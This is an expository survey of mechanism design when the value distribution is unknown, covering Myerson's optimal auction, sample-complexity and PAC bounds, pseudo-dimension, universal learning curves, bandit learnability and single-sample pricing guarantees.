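# Learning a mechanism from agents' behaviour when the distribution of types is unknown

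## What problem does a designer face without a known type distribution?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how a designer can write rules for people who know things the designer does not. A mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction, a price or a contract, that turns the choices of agents (bidders, buyers, workers) into an outcome and payments. The designer is the seller in a sale and the principal in a contract. An agent's type is its private information. In a sale, this is usually the agent's value, the most it would pay for the item.

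The standard theory assumes that the designer doesn't know any agent's type but does know the type distribution, the probability distribution from which types are drawn. Real sellers seldom know this distribution. They have old bids, sales records and refused offers, all of which come from people responding to rules that the seller chose. Learning a mechanism roughly means using such observations to choose rules that do nearly as well as the best rules for the true distribution.

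### One seller and one buyer

A seller has a single item, worthless to the seller if unsold, and faces one buyer who values it at v. The seller would like to charge exactly v, but asking the buyer to report v does not work, because a buyer who must pay whatever it reports will report next to nothing. A posted price, which the buyer accepts or refuses, removes the incentive to understate v. At price p the buyer gains v − p by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it accepts when v is above p.

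The seller could run the same sale by asking the buyer to report a value and selling the item at price p if the report is at least p. The buyer can't gain by lying, because the report affects whether the buyer gets the item but not the price. A mechanism in which no agent can gain by misreporting its type is called incentive compatible, or truthful.

There are many other ways to sell, such as haggling, entry fees or a price that falls until someone accepts it. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981), on which most of this literature builds, showed that the seller can restrict the search to truthful mechanisms, in which agents merely report their types. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some truthful mechanism gives everyone the same expected payoff.

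In the proof, the designer collects the reports, works out what each agent would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. If an agent could gain by lying, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as though it had another type, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. But the designer must know those strategies to do the conversion, and in many games they depend on what agents believe about one another's types.

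With one buyer, the best truthful mechanism is a posted price, so only the number p remains to be chosen. Let F(p) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most p, and f(p) the corresponding density. The buyer accepts with probability 1 − F(p), so expected revenue is

p(1 − F(p)).

A small increase in the price brings in more from buyers who still accept, at a rate of 1 − F(p). It loses the whole price on buyers who were just willing to pay, at a rate of p·f(p). At the best price the two rates are equal, which gives

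p − (1 − F(p))/f(p) = 0.

For values uniform on [0,1], F(p) = p and expected revenue is p(1 − p). The best price is 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. The average value is 1/2, so the seller captures half of what it could get if it knew each buyer's value. The buyer keeps 1/8 on average, and the remaining 1/8 is lost because the seller turns away buyers who value the item at less than 1/2. The seller has to refuse these buyers for its price to be credible. Myerson points out, for the same example on a scale of 0 to 100, that if the seller always sold, the buyer would never admit to more than a trivial value.

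A wrong distribution can greatly reduce a seller's revenue. Suppose the seller overestimates demand, believing that values are uniform on [0,2] when they are really uniform on [0,1]. It posts a price of 1, never sells, and earns nothing. If it makes the opposite mistake, it posts 1/2 instead of 1 and earns 3/8 instead of 1/2, a loss of a quarter.

### Myerson's optimal auction

The left side of the equation for the best price has a name. The virtual value of a bidder with value v is

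φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The virtual value is the revenue the seller can hope to extract by serving a bidder with value v. The subtracted term is the revenue the seller gives up to keep bidders honest. If the seller lets a bidder win at value v, any bidder with a higher value could pretend to have value v, so the seller must leave the higher-value bidder enough profit not to. This costs more when there is more probability above v relative to the density at v.

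Myerson proved that the expected revenue of any truthful auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, counted as zero when nobody wins. This holds when values are independent, the item is worth nothing to the seller, and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no gain. So the seller should maximize virtual value. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, summarize the rule, under which the bidder with the largest non-negative virtual value wins and pays the threshold value above which it wins. If every virtual value is negative, the seller keeps the item.

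When bidders' values come from different distributions, the revenue-maximising auction doesn't always give the item to the bidder who values it most. Suppose Ann's value is uniform on [0,1] and Bob's is uniform on [0,2]. Their virtual values are then 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If Ann's value is 0.8 and Bob's is 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so Ann wins. She pays 0.7, the value at which her virtual value would tie with Bob's. Bob's virtual value is lower than Ann's would be at the same value, which keeps him from passing himself off as a low-value buyer.

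When all bidders share one distribution and virtual values rise with values, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, but the seller won't sell below the reserve. The reserve is the value at which φ is zero. For the uniform distribution on [0,1], φ(v) = 2v − 1, so the reserve is 1/2, the same as the posted price for one buyer. With two such bidders, the auction earns 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 without a reserve. The reserve does not depend on the number of bidders, as Shah notes in lecture slides for a University of Toronto course, so in this symmetric case the seller has to find only one number.

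The rule works only if virtual values do not fall as values rise. Otherwise a bidder could improve its chances by understating its value, and the auction would not be truthful. Distributions that meet this condition are called regular. A stronger condition is monotone hazard rate (MHR), which requires that the hazard rate f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises. The hazard rate is, loosely, the chance that a value is v given that it is at least v. The uniform distribution on [0,1] is MHR because its hazard rate, 1/(1 − v), rises with v. The exponential distribution just meets the condition because its hazard rate is constant.

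MHR rules out heavy tails, but regularity allows some of them. For example, the distribution F(v) = 1 − 1/v² for v ≥ 1 is not MHR, because its hazard rate, 2/v, falls as v rises, but it is regular, because its virtual value, v/2, rises. Regularity typically fails in a market with two separate groups, such as students who would pay about 10 for a piece of software and firms that would pay about 100. The density between the groups is close to zero, so the virtual value drops sharply there. Myerson handled such cases by "ironing", in which the seller averages virtual values over the affected range and gives every bidder whose value lies in it the same priority.

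### Where knowledge of the distribution enters

F and f determine the reserve price and the winner through the virtual value. Myerson observed that once the rule for choosing the winner is in place, the payment formula contains no densities, so bidders still want to take part and tell the truth even if the seller has the densities wrong. The paper gives the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning that a bad estimate still costs the seller money. Learning is plausible because a seller can use an estimated distribution and keep the auction truthful, as long as no bidder's report affects the estimate that determines that bidder's own terms.

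The separation depends on independent values. In Myerson's example with correlated values, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, and they are more likely than not to have the same value. The optimal auction requires a bidder who reports 10 to take a side bet, paying 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and receiving 15 if the other reports 10. Myerson assumes that when one bidder's value is 10, the other's is half as likely to be 100 as 10, so the bet is worth zero on average to an honest bidder. If the two values were equally likely, the bidder would lose 7.5 on average, and a bidder who knew this would stay away. A mistake about the probabilities then reduces participation as well as revenue.

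The economist Robert Wilson made the general objection to designs of this kind in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (1987). He argued that game theory is good at working out the consequences of trading rules that everyone knows, but weak where it also assumes that things like one agent's probability assessment of another's preferences are common knowledge (known to all, and known by all to be known). He expected progress to come from "repeated weakening of the common knowledge assumptions". Economists have since built on this argument to call for "detail-free" mechanisms, whose rules do not use the distribution.

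A designer who wants the item to go to whoever values it most can run a second-price auction with no reserve, without knowing the type distribution F. Maximizing revenue is harder because, as *Market Research and Market Design* (Baliga and Vohra, 2003) stresses, the revenue-maximizing rule changes with F. In the paper's pricing model, the seller must know F to choose the posted price, while buyers only need to compare that price with their own values.

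### Replacing the assumption with data

A seller who doesn't know the distribution can do market research before setting the price. Baliga and Vohra point out that this takes time, that the sample may be small, and that the people in it may be future customers with a reason to mislead. Another remedy, which they trace to earlier work by Bernard Caillaud and Jacques Robert, is to let the bidders reveal the distribution through their equilibrium behaviour. This costs the seller nothing extra, but it replaces the assumption that the seller knows the distribution with the assumption that the bidders do.

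Two economics papers from 2003 instead used data from the sale itself. In *Optimal Pricing Mechanisms with Unknown Demand*, Segal (2003) studied a seller with many units and many buyers, and found that the optimal mechanism sets each buyer's price from the demand inferred from the other buyers' bids. Baliga and Vohra independently reached a similar design, in which the seller leaves out buyer i's bid, treats the remaining bids as the whole distribution, and offers buyer i the price that would have earned the most against them. Buyer i's bid doesn't affect the price buyer i is offered, so buyer i gains nothing by misreporting. As the number of buyers grows, the estimates converge to F, and profit per buyer converges to what a seller who knew F would earn.

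Segal's seller has prior beliefs about which distributions are likely, while Baliga and Vohra's has none and relies on the law of large numbers. Segal found that profit can approach the known-demand level substantially faster than when the seller tries prices one after another. This makes sense because the seller learns a buyer's whole value from a truthful bid, but learns from a purchase only that the value was above some price.

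Neither result establishes how many buyers are enough when a seller has a rich menu of possible prices. Computer scientists approached this with tools from machine learning, where the usual question is how many examples a learner needs before a rule that fits them also works on new cases. In *Mechanism design via machine learning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2005) showed how to turn an algorithm that finds good prices for known values into a truthful mechanism for unknown ones. The basic mechanism splits the bidders at random into two groups and offers each group the prices that would have done best on the other. It comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the algorithm's own guarantee if there are enough bidders for the complexity of the prices under consideration.

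In a later line of work, which Guo and colleagues date from a paper by Richard Cole and Tim Roughgarden, the seller already has independent samples from the bidders' distributions and must use them to design an auction for new bidders. This is a cleaner statistical problem, but it leaves open how the seller got the samples.

### Auctions that need no distribution

A seller could also decide not to learn the distribution. If n bidders have independent values from one regular distribution, a second-price auction with no reserve earns at least 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue. This follows from a 1996 theorem by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, which shows that one extra bidder is worth at least as much as knowing the distribution, so the second-price auction with n bidders earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n − 1. Removing one bidder lowers the optimal revenue by at most a fraction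 1/n, because the seller could simulate the missing bidder with a random draw and keep the payments of the others, who on average contribute (n − 1)/n of the total.

With 20 bidders the guarantee is 95% of the optimal revenue, so data can add little. With two bidders it is only half. The second-price auction does better than that under the uniform distribution, where it earns 1/3, or 80% of the optimal 5/12, but under some regular distributions it does not. If F(v) = v/(1 + v), the auction without a reserve earns n − 1 on average, while a seller who keeps raising the reserve can get arbitrarily close to n. With one bidder the second-price auction earns nothing, because there is no second bid, and the guarantee is zero. Shops, and websites that sell to one visitor at a time, are in this position.

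Neeman (2003), in *The effectiveness of English auctions*, dropped independence and regularity too. In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. If bidders know their own values, the result is the same as in a second-price auction. Neeman's seller knows only the number of bidders and a lower bound on their average value, as a share of the highest possible value. Neeman compares the auction's revenue with the expected value of the top bidder, which is at least as high as the best achievable revenue. With 12 bidders, an average value of at least 60% of the highest possible value, and values that are not negatively correlated, the auction with no reserve price earns more than 80% of the top bidder's expected value in the worst case.

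If values may be correlated in any way, Neeman's formula gives about 56% for the same 12 bidders. A reserve price based on the average alone does not improve on the 56%, because the seller cannot tell which of the possible environments it is in. A reserve fitted to the actual environment can raise revenue substantially. In Neeman's extreme case, one of two bidders has value 1 and the other has value 0, and a reserve of 1 raises revenue from nothing to the full value of the item.

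*Competitive Auctions* belongs to a line of work, begun by Andrew Goldberg and colleagues, that assumes even less. It posits no distribution and judges truthful auctions by their performance on the worst possible list of values. Baliga and Vohra recount that if the benchmark is the revenue from the best single price, no truthful auction can guarantee any fixed fraction of it on every list. If one bidder would pay a million and everyone else would pay 1, the seller cannot tell from the other bids that anyone would pay a million. Guarantees become possible when the benchmark price must sell at least two units. Baliga and Vohra fairly object that this leaves no natural benchmark, but a seller with no reason to think tomorrow's buyers will resemble today's may have no better approach.

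### Three sources of data

When the distribution of types stays the same, data are useful to a seller, and what the seller can do with them depends on how it collected them. Suppose a buyer's value is 0.8 and the price is 0.5.

In the easiest case, the seller observes value samples, each of which is one agent's full value, such as 0.8. The only difficulty is then the statistical one of how many samples the seller needs to design a good auction.

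More often the seller offers a price, say 0.5, to a buyer who will not return, and sees only whether the buyer accepts. This is a pricing query. The buyer answers honestly because the answer can't affect any price they face later, but a yes at 0.5 does not distinguish a value of 0.8 from one of 0.51. The seller also has to choose which price to test, and each test is a real offer that may earn less than the best price would have. Guo and colleagues make the same distinction between auctions that reveal the bidder's value and posted prices that reveal only whether the bidder buys.

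The buyer may also be a recurring agent, who takes part in many rounds and can gain by influencing the seller's later choices. A recurring buyer who values the good at 0.8 may refuse a price of 0.5 today, giving up a gain of 0.3, hoping to pay 0.2 from next week on. The seller's data is then endogenous, meaning that it comes from an agent whom the learned price will affect, and the refusal no longer shows that the buyer's value is below 0.5.

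## What does it mean for a mechanism to be learnable?

A seller with finite data can't expect to find exactly the best mechanism, and an unlucky sample can mislead any seller. A definition of learning therefore has to state how large an error is allowed, how often the seller may exceed it, and which distributions these limits must hold for. The definition is simplest when the seller has independent samples of values.

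### PAC learnability

The usual definition comes from the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class of distributions is PAC learnable if there is a procedure that can learn a mechanism for any distribution in the class to any desired accuracy ε and failure probability δ. This means that for each ε and δ there is a number m, the same for every distribution in the class, such that m samples give the procedure a probability of at least 1 − δ of choosing a mechanism whose expected revenue is within ε of the best. The smallest such m is the sample complexity.

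The sample size m may depend on ε, δ and the class of distributions, but not on which distribution in the class is the true one, because the seller does not know this.

*The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Cole and Roughgarden, 2015) frames the question this way for auctions, but drops δ and requires only high expected revenue, averaged over both the samples and the new bidders. *A Sample Complexity Measure with Applications to Learning Optimal Auctions* (Syrgkanis, 2017) shows that a guarantee on the average still limits the chance of falling far short of the best mechanism. The shortfall is never negative, so if it averages 0.01, the chance that it exceeds 0.1 is at most 10%.

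"Within ε of the best" can mean earning at least the best revenue minus ε, which is an additive guarantee, or at least 1 − ε times the best revenue, which is a multiplicative guarantee. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. If the best price earns 0.25, the seller can lose 4% of the revenue and still meet the additive guarantee. If the best price earns 0.01, the seller can meet the additive guarantee by selling nothing, while the multiplicative one still requires earning 0.0099. An additive guarantee implies a multiplicative one when the seller knows that the optimal revenue is above some positive amount. When values can be very large, the additive guarantee is harder to meet, because a seller who could earn 10,000 must come within 0.01 of that amount.

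### Why the seller must assume something

No procedure can PAC learn the class of all distributions, even with one buyer and a multiplicative guarantee. In an example from Cole and Roughgarden, the buyer's value is H² with probability 1/H and 0 otherwise. The optimal price is H², which earns H on average. But the chance that m samples are all 0 is at least 1 − m/H, so a seller with far fewer than H samples will probably see only zeros.

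Such a seller has to guess H. With 100 samples, the data will almost certainly look the same whether H is 10,000 or 1,000,000. The right price is 100 million if H is 10,000 and a trillion if H is 1,000,000. A seller that posts a trillion when H is 10,000 never sells, and one that posts 100 million when H is 1,000,000 earns 100 on average instead of 1,000,000. Choosing the price at random does not help, because the price has to be close to H², and the seller cannot give a substantial probability to each of infinitely many separate ranges. So for any number of samples m, there is some H for which the seller earns only a small fraction of the best possible revenue.

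The seller must therefore assume something about the tail of the distribution. It may know an upper limit on values, or assume regularity or MHR. Regularity works because it ensures that the optimal revenue does not depend on very rare buyers. Syrgkanis notes that a seller facing regular distributions can cap the values at a suitable level and lose only a fraction ε of the revenue.

### Uniform convergence and pseudo-dimension

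The natural procedure is empirical revenue maximization (ERM), in which the seller chooses the mechanism that would have earned the most on the samples. The average revenue of any one mechanism on the samples converges to its expected revenue, but a seller who searches through many mechanisms may overfit by choosing one whose average is high only by chance.

ERM chooses a nearly optimal mechanism from the class if average revenue on the samples is close to true revenue for every mechanism in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Suppose the two are within ε of each other for every mechanism. The best mechanism's sample average is then at least its true revenue minus ε. The mechanism that ERM chooses has a sample average at least as high, and its true revenue is at most ε below that average. It therefore earns at most 2ε less than the best mechanism.

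For a finite class, the cost of searching is small. If revenue lies between 0 and 1 and there are N mechanisms, standard probability bounds give uniform convergence, with probability 1 − δ, from

m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With 1,000 candidate prices and ε and δ both equal to 0.05, this is 2,120 samples. Doubling the number of prices adds only about 140 more, because N enters through its logarithm.

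Most classes of mechanisms are infinite, so counting their members is useless. Learnability depends instead on how many different patterns of revenue a class can produce on a finite set of samples, which the pseudo-dimension measures. Suppose each sample in a set has a revenue target. The class shatters the set if, for every subset of the samples, some mechanism in the class meets the targets on exactly that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter with suitable targets.

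Posted prices have pseudo-dimension 2, which means they can produce every pattern of met and missed revenue targets for some set of two buyers, but not for any set of three. A price meets a buyer's target when it lies between the target and the buyer's value. Suppose two buyers have values 0.6 and 0.9 and targets 0.3 and 0.5. A price of 0.1 misses both targets, 0.4 meets only the first, 0.55 meets both, and 0.8 meets only the second, since the first buyer refuses to pay it. Three buyers give three intervals with six endpoints, so the pattern can change at most six times as the price rises from zero. Prices can therefore produce at most seven of the eight patterns required for three buyers.

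By a standard theorem that Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2015) apply in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions*, a class with pseudo-dimension d and revenues between 0 and H has uniform convergence within ε, with probability 1 − δ, once m is of the order of

(H/ε)² · (d ln(H/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

The pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension, an older measure for yes-or-no classification. A class of classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A class of mechanisms is learnable if its pseudo-dimension is finite, but some classes of mechanisms for selling several items are learnable even though their pseudo-dimension is unbounded.

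Syrgkanis proved many of the same results more simply by analysing the behaviour of ERM itself. A seller who maximizes revenue on the samples can always choose one of the sampled values as the price. If the price lies between two sampled values, raising it to the upper one loses no sale in the sample and earns more on each. So with m samples, ERM can output at most m different prices, however many are possible. For values between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is therefore at most √(2 ln(2m)/m), which is about 0.045 with 10,000 samples.

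### Rich classes and small classes

When several bidders' values come from different distributions, the seller must choose a class of auctions as well as an auction within it. The class may contain no good auction if it is too small, and the seller may overfit if it is too large. Morgenstern and Roughgarden call the first loss representation error and the second learning error, and they designed a family of auctions in which the seller can trade one off against the other by adjusting a single number, t.

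In a t-level auction, each bidder has t thresholds. The bidder who clears the most thresholds wins, but a bidder who clears none cannot win. A fixed order settles ties. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which makes the auction truthful.

In the paper's example there are four levels and three bidders, and ties go to a before b and to b before c. The thresholds are:

| Bidder | Thresholds |
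|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| b | 1.5, 5, 9, 10 |
| c | 1.7, 3.9, 6, 7 |

Suppose bidders a, b and c have values of 8.5, 6 and 5. Then a clears all four thresholds, while b and c clear two each. Bidder a wins and pays 4, the second threshold, because a wins ties and so needed to clear only two. If the values are instead 5, 6 and 6.5, c clears three thresholds and the others clear two. Bidder c wins and pays 6, the third threshold, because c would have lost a tie.

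A seller can use these auctions to approximate Myerson's by setting the thresholds so that each level corresponds to a narrow band of virtual values. The auction then differs from Myerson's only when the top bidders fall in the same band, where choosing the wrong one loses little revenue. For values between 1 and H, about 1/ε + log(H)/ε levels are enough to earn a 1 − ε fraction of the optimal revenue, whatever the bidders' distributions, as long as they are independent.

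The class is also small enough to learn, because with n bidders its pseudo-dimension is at most of the order of nt log(nt). The bound comes from counting patterns, as in the posted-price case. Who wins on each sample, and which threshold the winner pays, depends only on how the nt thresholds and the nm sampled values are ordered. The number of such orderings grows only as a power of m. Within one ordering, moving a threshold changes only the winner's payment, which adds another factor that is a power of m. Shattering m samples requires 2^m patterns, and 2^m grows faster than any fixed power of m, so m cannot be large.

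Syrgkanis's version of the bound quantifies the trade-off. With n bidders, m samples, and revenue and virtual values of at most 1, a seller using t levels loses at most about 1/t in representation and √(2nt ln(2m)/m) in learning. With 5 bidders and a million samples, the total is 0.23 for 5 levels, 0.10 for 30 and 0.18 for 200. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real seller would probably lose less, but adding levels eventually does harm unless the seller also collects more data.

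Morgenstern and Roughgarden point out that, by Cole and Roughgarden's lower bounds, any class of auctions rich enough to come close to the optimum for all MHR bidders must have a pseudo-dimension that grows polynomially with the number of bidders. Their result on t-level auctions covers only how much data is needed, and they give no efficient way to compute the best such auction for a given sample.

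### From regret to a batch guarantee

So far the seller has collected all its samples before choosing a mechanism. A seller that must choose one in every round while still learning needs a different standard. Its regret after T rounds is the revenue the best fixed mechanism would have earned over those rounds, minus the revenue the seller earned. A procedure is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. This definition doesn't require a distribution, because the seller can compare the two totals on any sequence of values.

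If the values come from one fixed distribution, a no-regret procedure also solves the batch problem. Huh and Kandasamy (2025) give the argument for the case of pricing in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*. The seller runs the procedure on T samples, one after another, and records the price the procedure would have posted in each round, then picks one of these T prices at random and uses it from then on.

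The procedure set each price before it received that round's value, so the value is independent of the price, and the expected revenue in the round equals the price's true expected revenue. Averaged over the rounds, the true expected revenue of the recorded prices falls short of the best price's by at most the regret divided by T. A price picked at random from them has the same expected shortfall. For example, if regret is at most 2√T, 10,000 samples give an expected shortfall of at most 0.02.

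Averaging the recorded prices can reduce revenue. Averaging works when the loss is a convex function of the choice, but lost revenue is not a convex function of the price. Suppose the buyer's value is 0.4 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Prices of 0.4 and 1 both earn 0.4 in expectation, but their average, 0.7, earns only 0.28. Picking one of the recorded prices at random avoids this problem, although the basic guarantee covers only the expected result. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) strengthens the guarantee for conversions of this type so that it holds with high probability.

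The conversion works only from online to batch learning. A batch learner has an easier task because it sees all the samples at once, so a good batch procedure need not have low regret. But *Multi-scale Online Learning and its Applications to Online Auctions* (2017) points out that any proof that batch learning needs many samples also shows that low regret needs many rounds.

If recurring buyers bid below their true values, a seller with low regret on the bids may still have high strategic regret, which compares its revenue with what truthful buyers would have paid. Learning may also be computationally infeasible. Huh and Kandasamy consider sellers who set prices as a linear function of features of the buyer or the good, plus a constant. They prove that, even with truthful buyers, no polynomial-time algorithm for setting such prices can guarantee that regret grows no faster than T raised to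 some power below 1, unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

### Learning one distribution at a time

The impossibility example depends on a worst case that changes with the sample size. For every sample size m, some H is large enough to mislead the seller. But if H is fixed, a seller who keeps collecting samples will eventually see the high value and learn the right price.

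Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) build on this point in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization*, which studies one seller, one item and one buyer. A learning curve is the expected shortfall of a procedure on one fixed distribution, as a function of the number of samples n. PAC learning bounds the upper envelope of these curves, which is the worst expected shortfall over all distributions at each n. Universal learning instead concerns how fast each curve falls. Bousquet and colleagues (2020) developed this framework for classification in *A Theory of Universal Learning*.

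The formal difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. Let R(n) be a rate, such as n^(−1/2).

- PAC: there are constants C and c such that, for every distribution in the class, the shortfall is at most C·R(cn) for all n.
- Universal: for every distribution in the class, there are constants C and c such that the shortfall is at most C·R(cn) for all n.

In the second version, the constants may depend on the distribution. This also removes the difference between additive and multiplicative error, because the optimal revenue is fixed for each distribution and the constant can absorb it.

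Hanneke and colleagues first show that ERM restricted to prices of at most log n is Bayes-consistent for all distributions, meaning that its expected revenue converges to the optimum. The cap eventually rises above any given price, so no good price is excluded forever. It also rises slowly enough for the error in a price's estimated revenue to go to zero. That error is the price times the error in the estimated chance of a sale, which shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), faster than log n grows.

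This is a guarantee about the limit and has little practical use by itself. With a million samples, the seller would not consider any price above 14. If the best price were 100, the seller would need about 10^43 samples before it could post that price.

No procedure can do much better without further assumptions. For any procedure and any rate, however slow, there is a fixed distribution with finite optimal revenue on which the procedure's shortfall exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. No price is optimal for these distributions, because revenue keeps rising towards a limit as the price increases. Each better price depends on buyers so rare that the current samples will probably not include one. Even a regular distribution can lack an optimal price. With F(v) = v/(1 + v), a price of p earns p/(p + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

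If some finite price is optimal, learning is much faster. The rates depend on which values the buyer can have:

| Possible values | Best universal rate | Procedure that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with a finite optimal price | Almost n^(−1/2) | ERM with a slowly rising price cap |
| Bounded | Slightly faster than n^(−1/2) | Plain ERM |
| Discrete and closed, with a finite optimal price | Almost exponential | ERM biased towards low prices |
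| Finitely many | Exponential | Plain ERM |

A set of values is discrete and closed if its members do not cluster around any point, as with whole numbers of cents. Near-exponential learning is impossible in the PAC framework because every procedure fails on some two-point distribution like the one in the impossibility example.

Even though real prices come in cents, a seller can need a very large number of samples before the exponential rate is informative, because the constants matter. For finitely many values, the exponent in the proof depends on the square of the gap between the best and second-best revenue, divided by the square of the highest value. If values go up to 100 and the gap is 0.01, the bound guarantees nothing until the seller has more than 500 million samples. The seller would lose little in the meantime by confusing two nearly equal prices, but the exponential rate would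 not describe its progress. A seller who does not know the distribution also does not know the constants, so it cannot use a universal rate to decide when to stop sampling, as it could with a PAC bound.

Plain ERM fails on some discrete distributions with infinitely many values. Hanneke and colleagues construct one in which the value is 1 or a power of 4, and the chance that it is at least 4^k is 1/(2·4^k) for k ≥ 1. A price of 1 always sells and earns 1, while a price of 4, 16 or any higher power of 4 earns only 1/2 on average. Suppose the seller has 4^k samples, for example 1,024. The expected number of samples worth 1,024 or more is 1/2, but there is about a 9% chance of at least two. When this happens, a price of 1,024 appears to earn at least 2, so ERM picks a higher price than the optimal 1 and loses at least half the revenue. The probability of this error is about the same at 4,096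 samples, 16,384 and so on, so the expected shortfall never converges to zero.

The biased version of ERM avoids this by choosing a high price only if it beats every lower sampled price by a margin that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

This failure is unusual because it requires the average value to be infinite. Alon, Babaioff and colleagues (2017) had already proved in *Submultiplicative Glivenko-Cantelli and Uniform Convergence of Revenues* that the sample revenues of all prices converge uniformly to the true ones if the average value is finite, and almost never do if it is infinite. The average in the example is infinite because each power of 4 contributes 3/8 to it. When the average is finite, plain ERM converges, although it may be slow if rare buyers have very high values.

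### When the seller sees only the reward of its own choice

A seller who uses pricing queries sees only what the posted price earned. In learning theory this is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. The true reward function gives each action's average reward and belongs to a known class. The class is bandit-learnable if, for every ε and δ, some fixed number of queries is enough to find an action within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ.

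*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proves that no combinatorial dimension identifies the learnable classes. Researchers had long hoped to find one that would, as a counterpart of the VC dimension. The paper calls a dimension combinatorial if a finite set of actions and a finite set of reward patterns on them are enough to show that the dimension is at least d. The VC dimension and all the standard measures in learning theory are combinatorial in this sense.

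Take any such dimension and a class whose dimension is at least d, with d actions that demonstrate this. Choose an action outside these d, and change every reward function in the class so that the reward of this extra action encodes the name of the function's best action. The rewards of the original d actions have not changed, so the dimension is still at least d. But the learner can now try the extra action, read the name of the best one from its reward, and try that. One of the two must be optimal, so two queries are always enough, however large the dimension is.

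Earlier impossibility results relied on set theory. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* describes one from 2019, in which Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed that whether a related problem is learnable can be independent of the standard axioms of mathematics.

The 2025 construction requires the learner to read a reward exactly, and noise can destroy the code. Brukhim and colleagues show that noise makes some classes unlearnable even though a single query is enough without it. When the noise can be arbitrary, a different kind of measure determines whether a class is learnable. This is the generalized maximin volume, which Steve Hanneke and Kun Wang introduced in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024). The learner picks an action at random from a distribution it chooses. The measure is the highest probability of landing within α of the best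 action that the learner can guarantee for every reward function in the class. The class is learnable exactly when this probability is positive for every α above zero.

Posted prices meet this condition when values lie between 0 and 1. Any price that is at most α below the best one sells at least as often and earns at most α less per sale. A price drawn uniformly from [0,1] therefore has at least an α chance of earning within α of the best price's expected revenue. If the best price is below α, every price does, because none can earn more than α in expectation. So a seller can learn a near-optimal price from purchases and refusals alone, for every distribution on [0,1].

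The same reasoning extends to a market where the distribution may change every round. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, proved that no-regret learning is then possible exactly when the class, expanded to include all averages of its reward functions, passes the test. For posted prices, the class already contains these averages, because the average of two revenue curves is the revenue curve of a mixed population of buyers.

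The measure determines whether a class is learnable, but it only loosely bounds how quickly. If its value is γ, learning can take anywhere from about log(1/γ) to about 1/γ queries. More precise results exist for problems with more structure. For example, *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a combinatorial dimension for classification in which the learner is told only whether its guess was right.

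Finding a good action quickly is also a different aim from earning well while searching, since the most informative price to test may earn very little. Brukhim and colleagues proved that no single procedure can always achieve both the fewest queries and the lowest regret.

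## How many observed values does a near-optimal auction need?

The number of value samples a seller needs depends on how close to the optimal revenue it wants to get, how heavy the tail of the value distribution is, and how many kinds of bidder it faces. If there is one buyer, whose value is drawn from a regular distribution, the seller can guarantee half of the optimal revenue with a single sample.

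### One sample

A seller who has seen only one value can charge the next buyer that amount. Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan (2015) built auctions on this idea in *Revenue maximization with a single sample*, using randomly chosen bids from the participants as reserve prices.

The proof that this earns at least half the optimum is short. Label each price by the probability q that the buyer accepts it, and let v(q) be the price with that probability. The revenue curve is then

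R(q) = q · v(q).

A sampled value is equally likely to land at any q between 0 and 1, so the seller's expected revenue is the average height of the curve, which is the area under it. The slope at q is the virtual value of v(q). For a regular distribution, the slope never rises as q rises, so the curve is concave. Because the curve is concave and starts and ends at or above zero, the area under it contains the triangle whose base runs from 0 to 1 and whose top is the curve's peak. The triangle's height is the optimal revenue, so its area is half of that.

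For values uniform on [0,1], v(q) = 1 − q and R(q) = q(1 − q). The area under R is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and the optimum is 1/4, so the seller gets two thirds of the optimum. In a second-price auction with two such bidders, each bidder faces the other's bid as a price. The auction earns 1/3, so each bidder pays the same 1/6 on average. Dhangwatnotai and colleagues derived the guarantee from Bulow and Klemperer's theorem that the two-bidder auction earns at least as much as the best price for one bidder.

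*Making the Most of Your Samples* (Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden, 2014) proves that no deterministic rule for setting a price from one sample guarantees more than half the optimal expected revenue for all regular distributions. Charging the sampled value earns exactly half when the distribution is F(v) = v/(1 + v), because expected revenue then falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the probability of sale rises from 0 to 1.

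Charging the sampled value also guarantees at most half of the optimum for MHR distributions, but for a different reason. If all values lie very close to 1, the price is nearly right, but the next buyer's value is below it half the time. A small discount fixes this, and Huang and colleagues showed that charging 85% of the sample earns at least 58.9% of the optimum for every MHR distribution.

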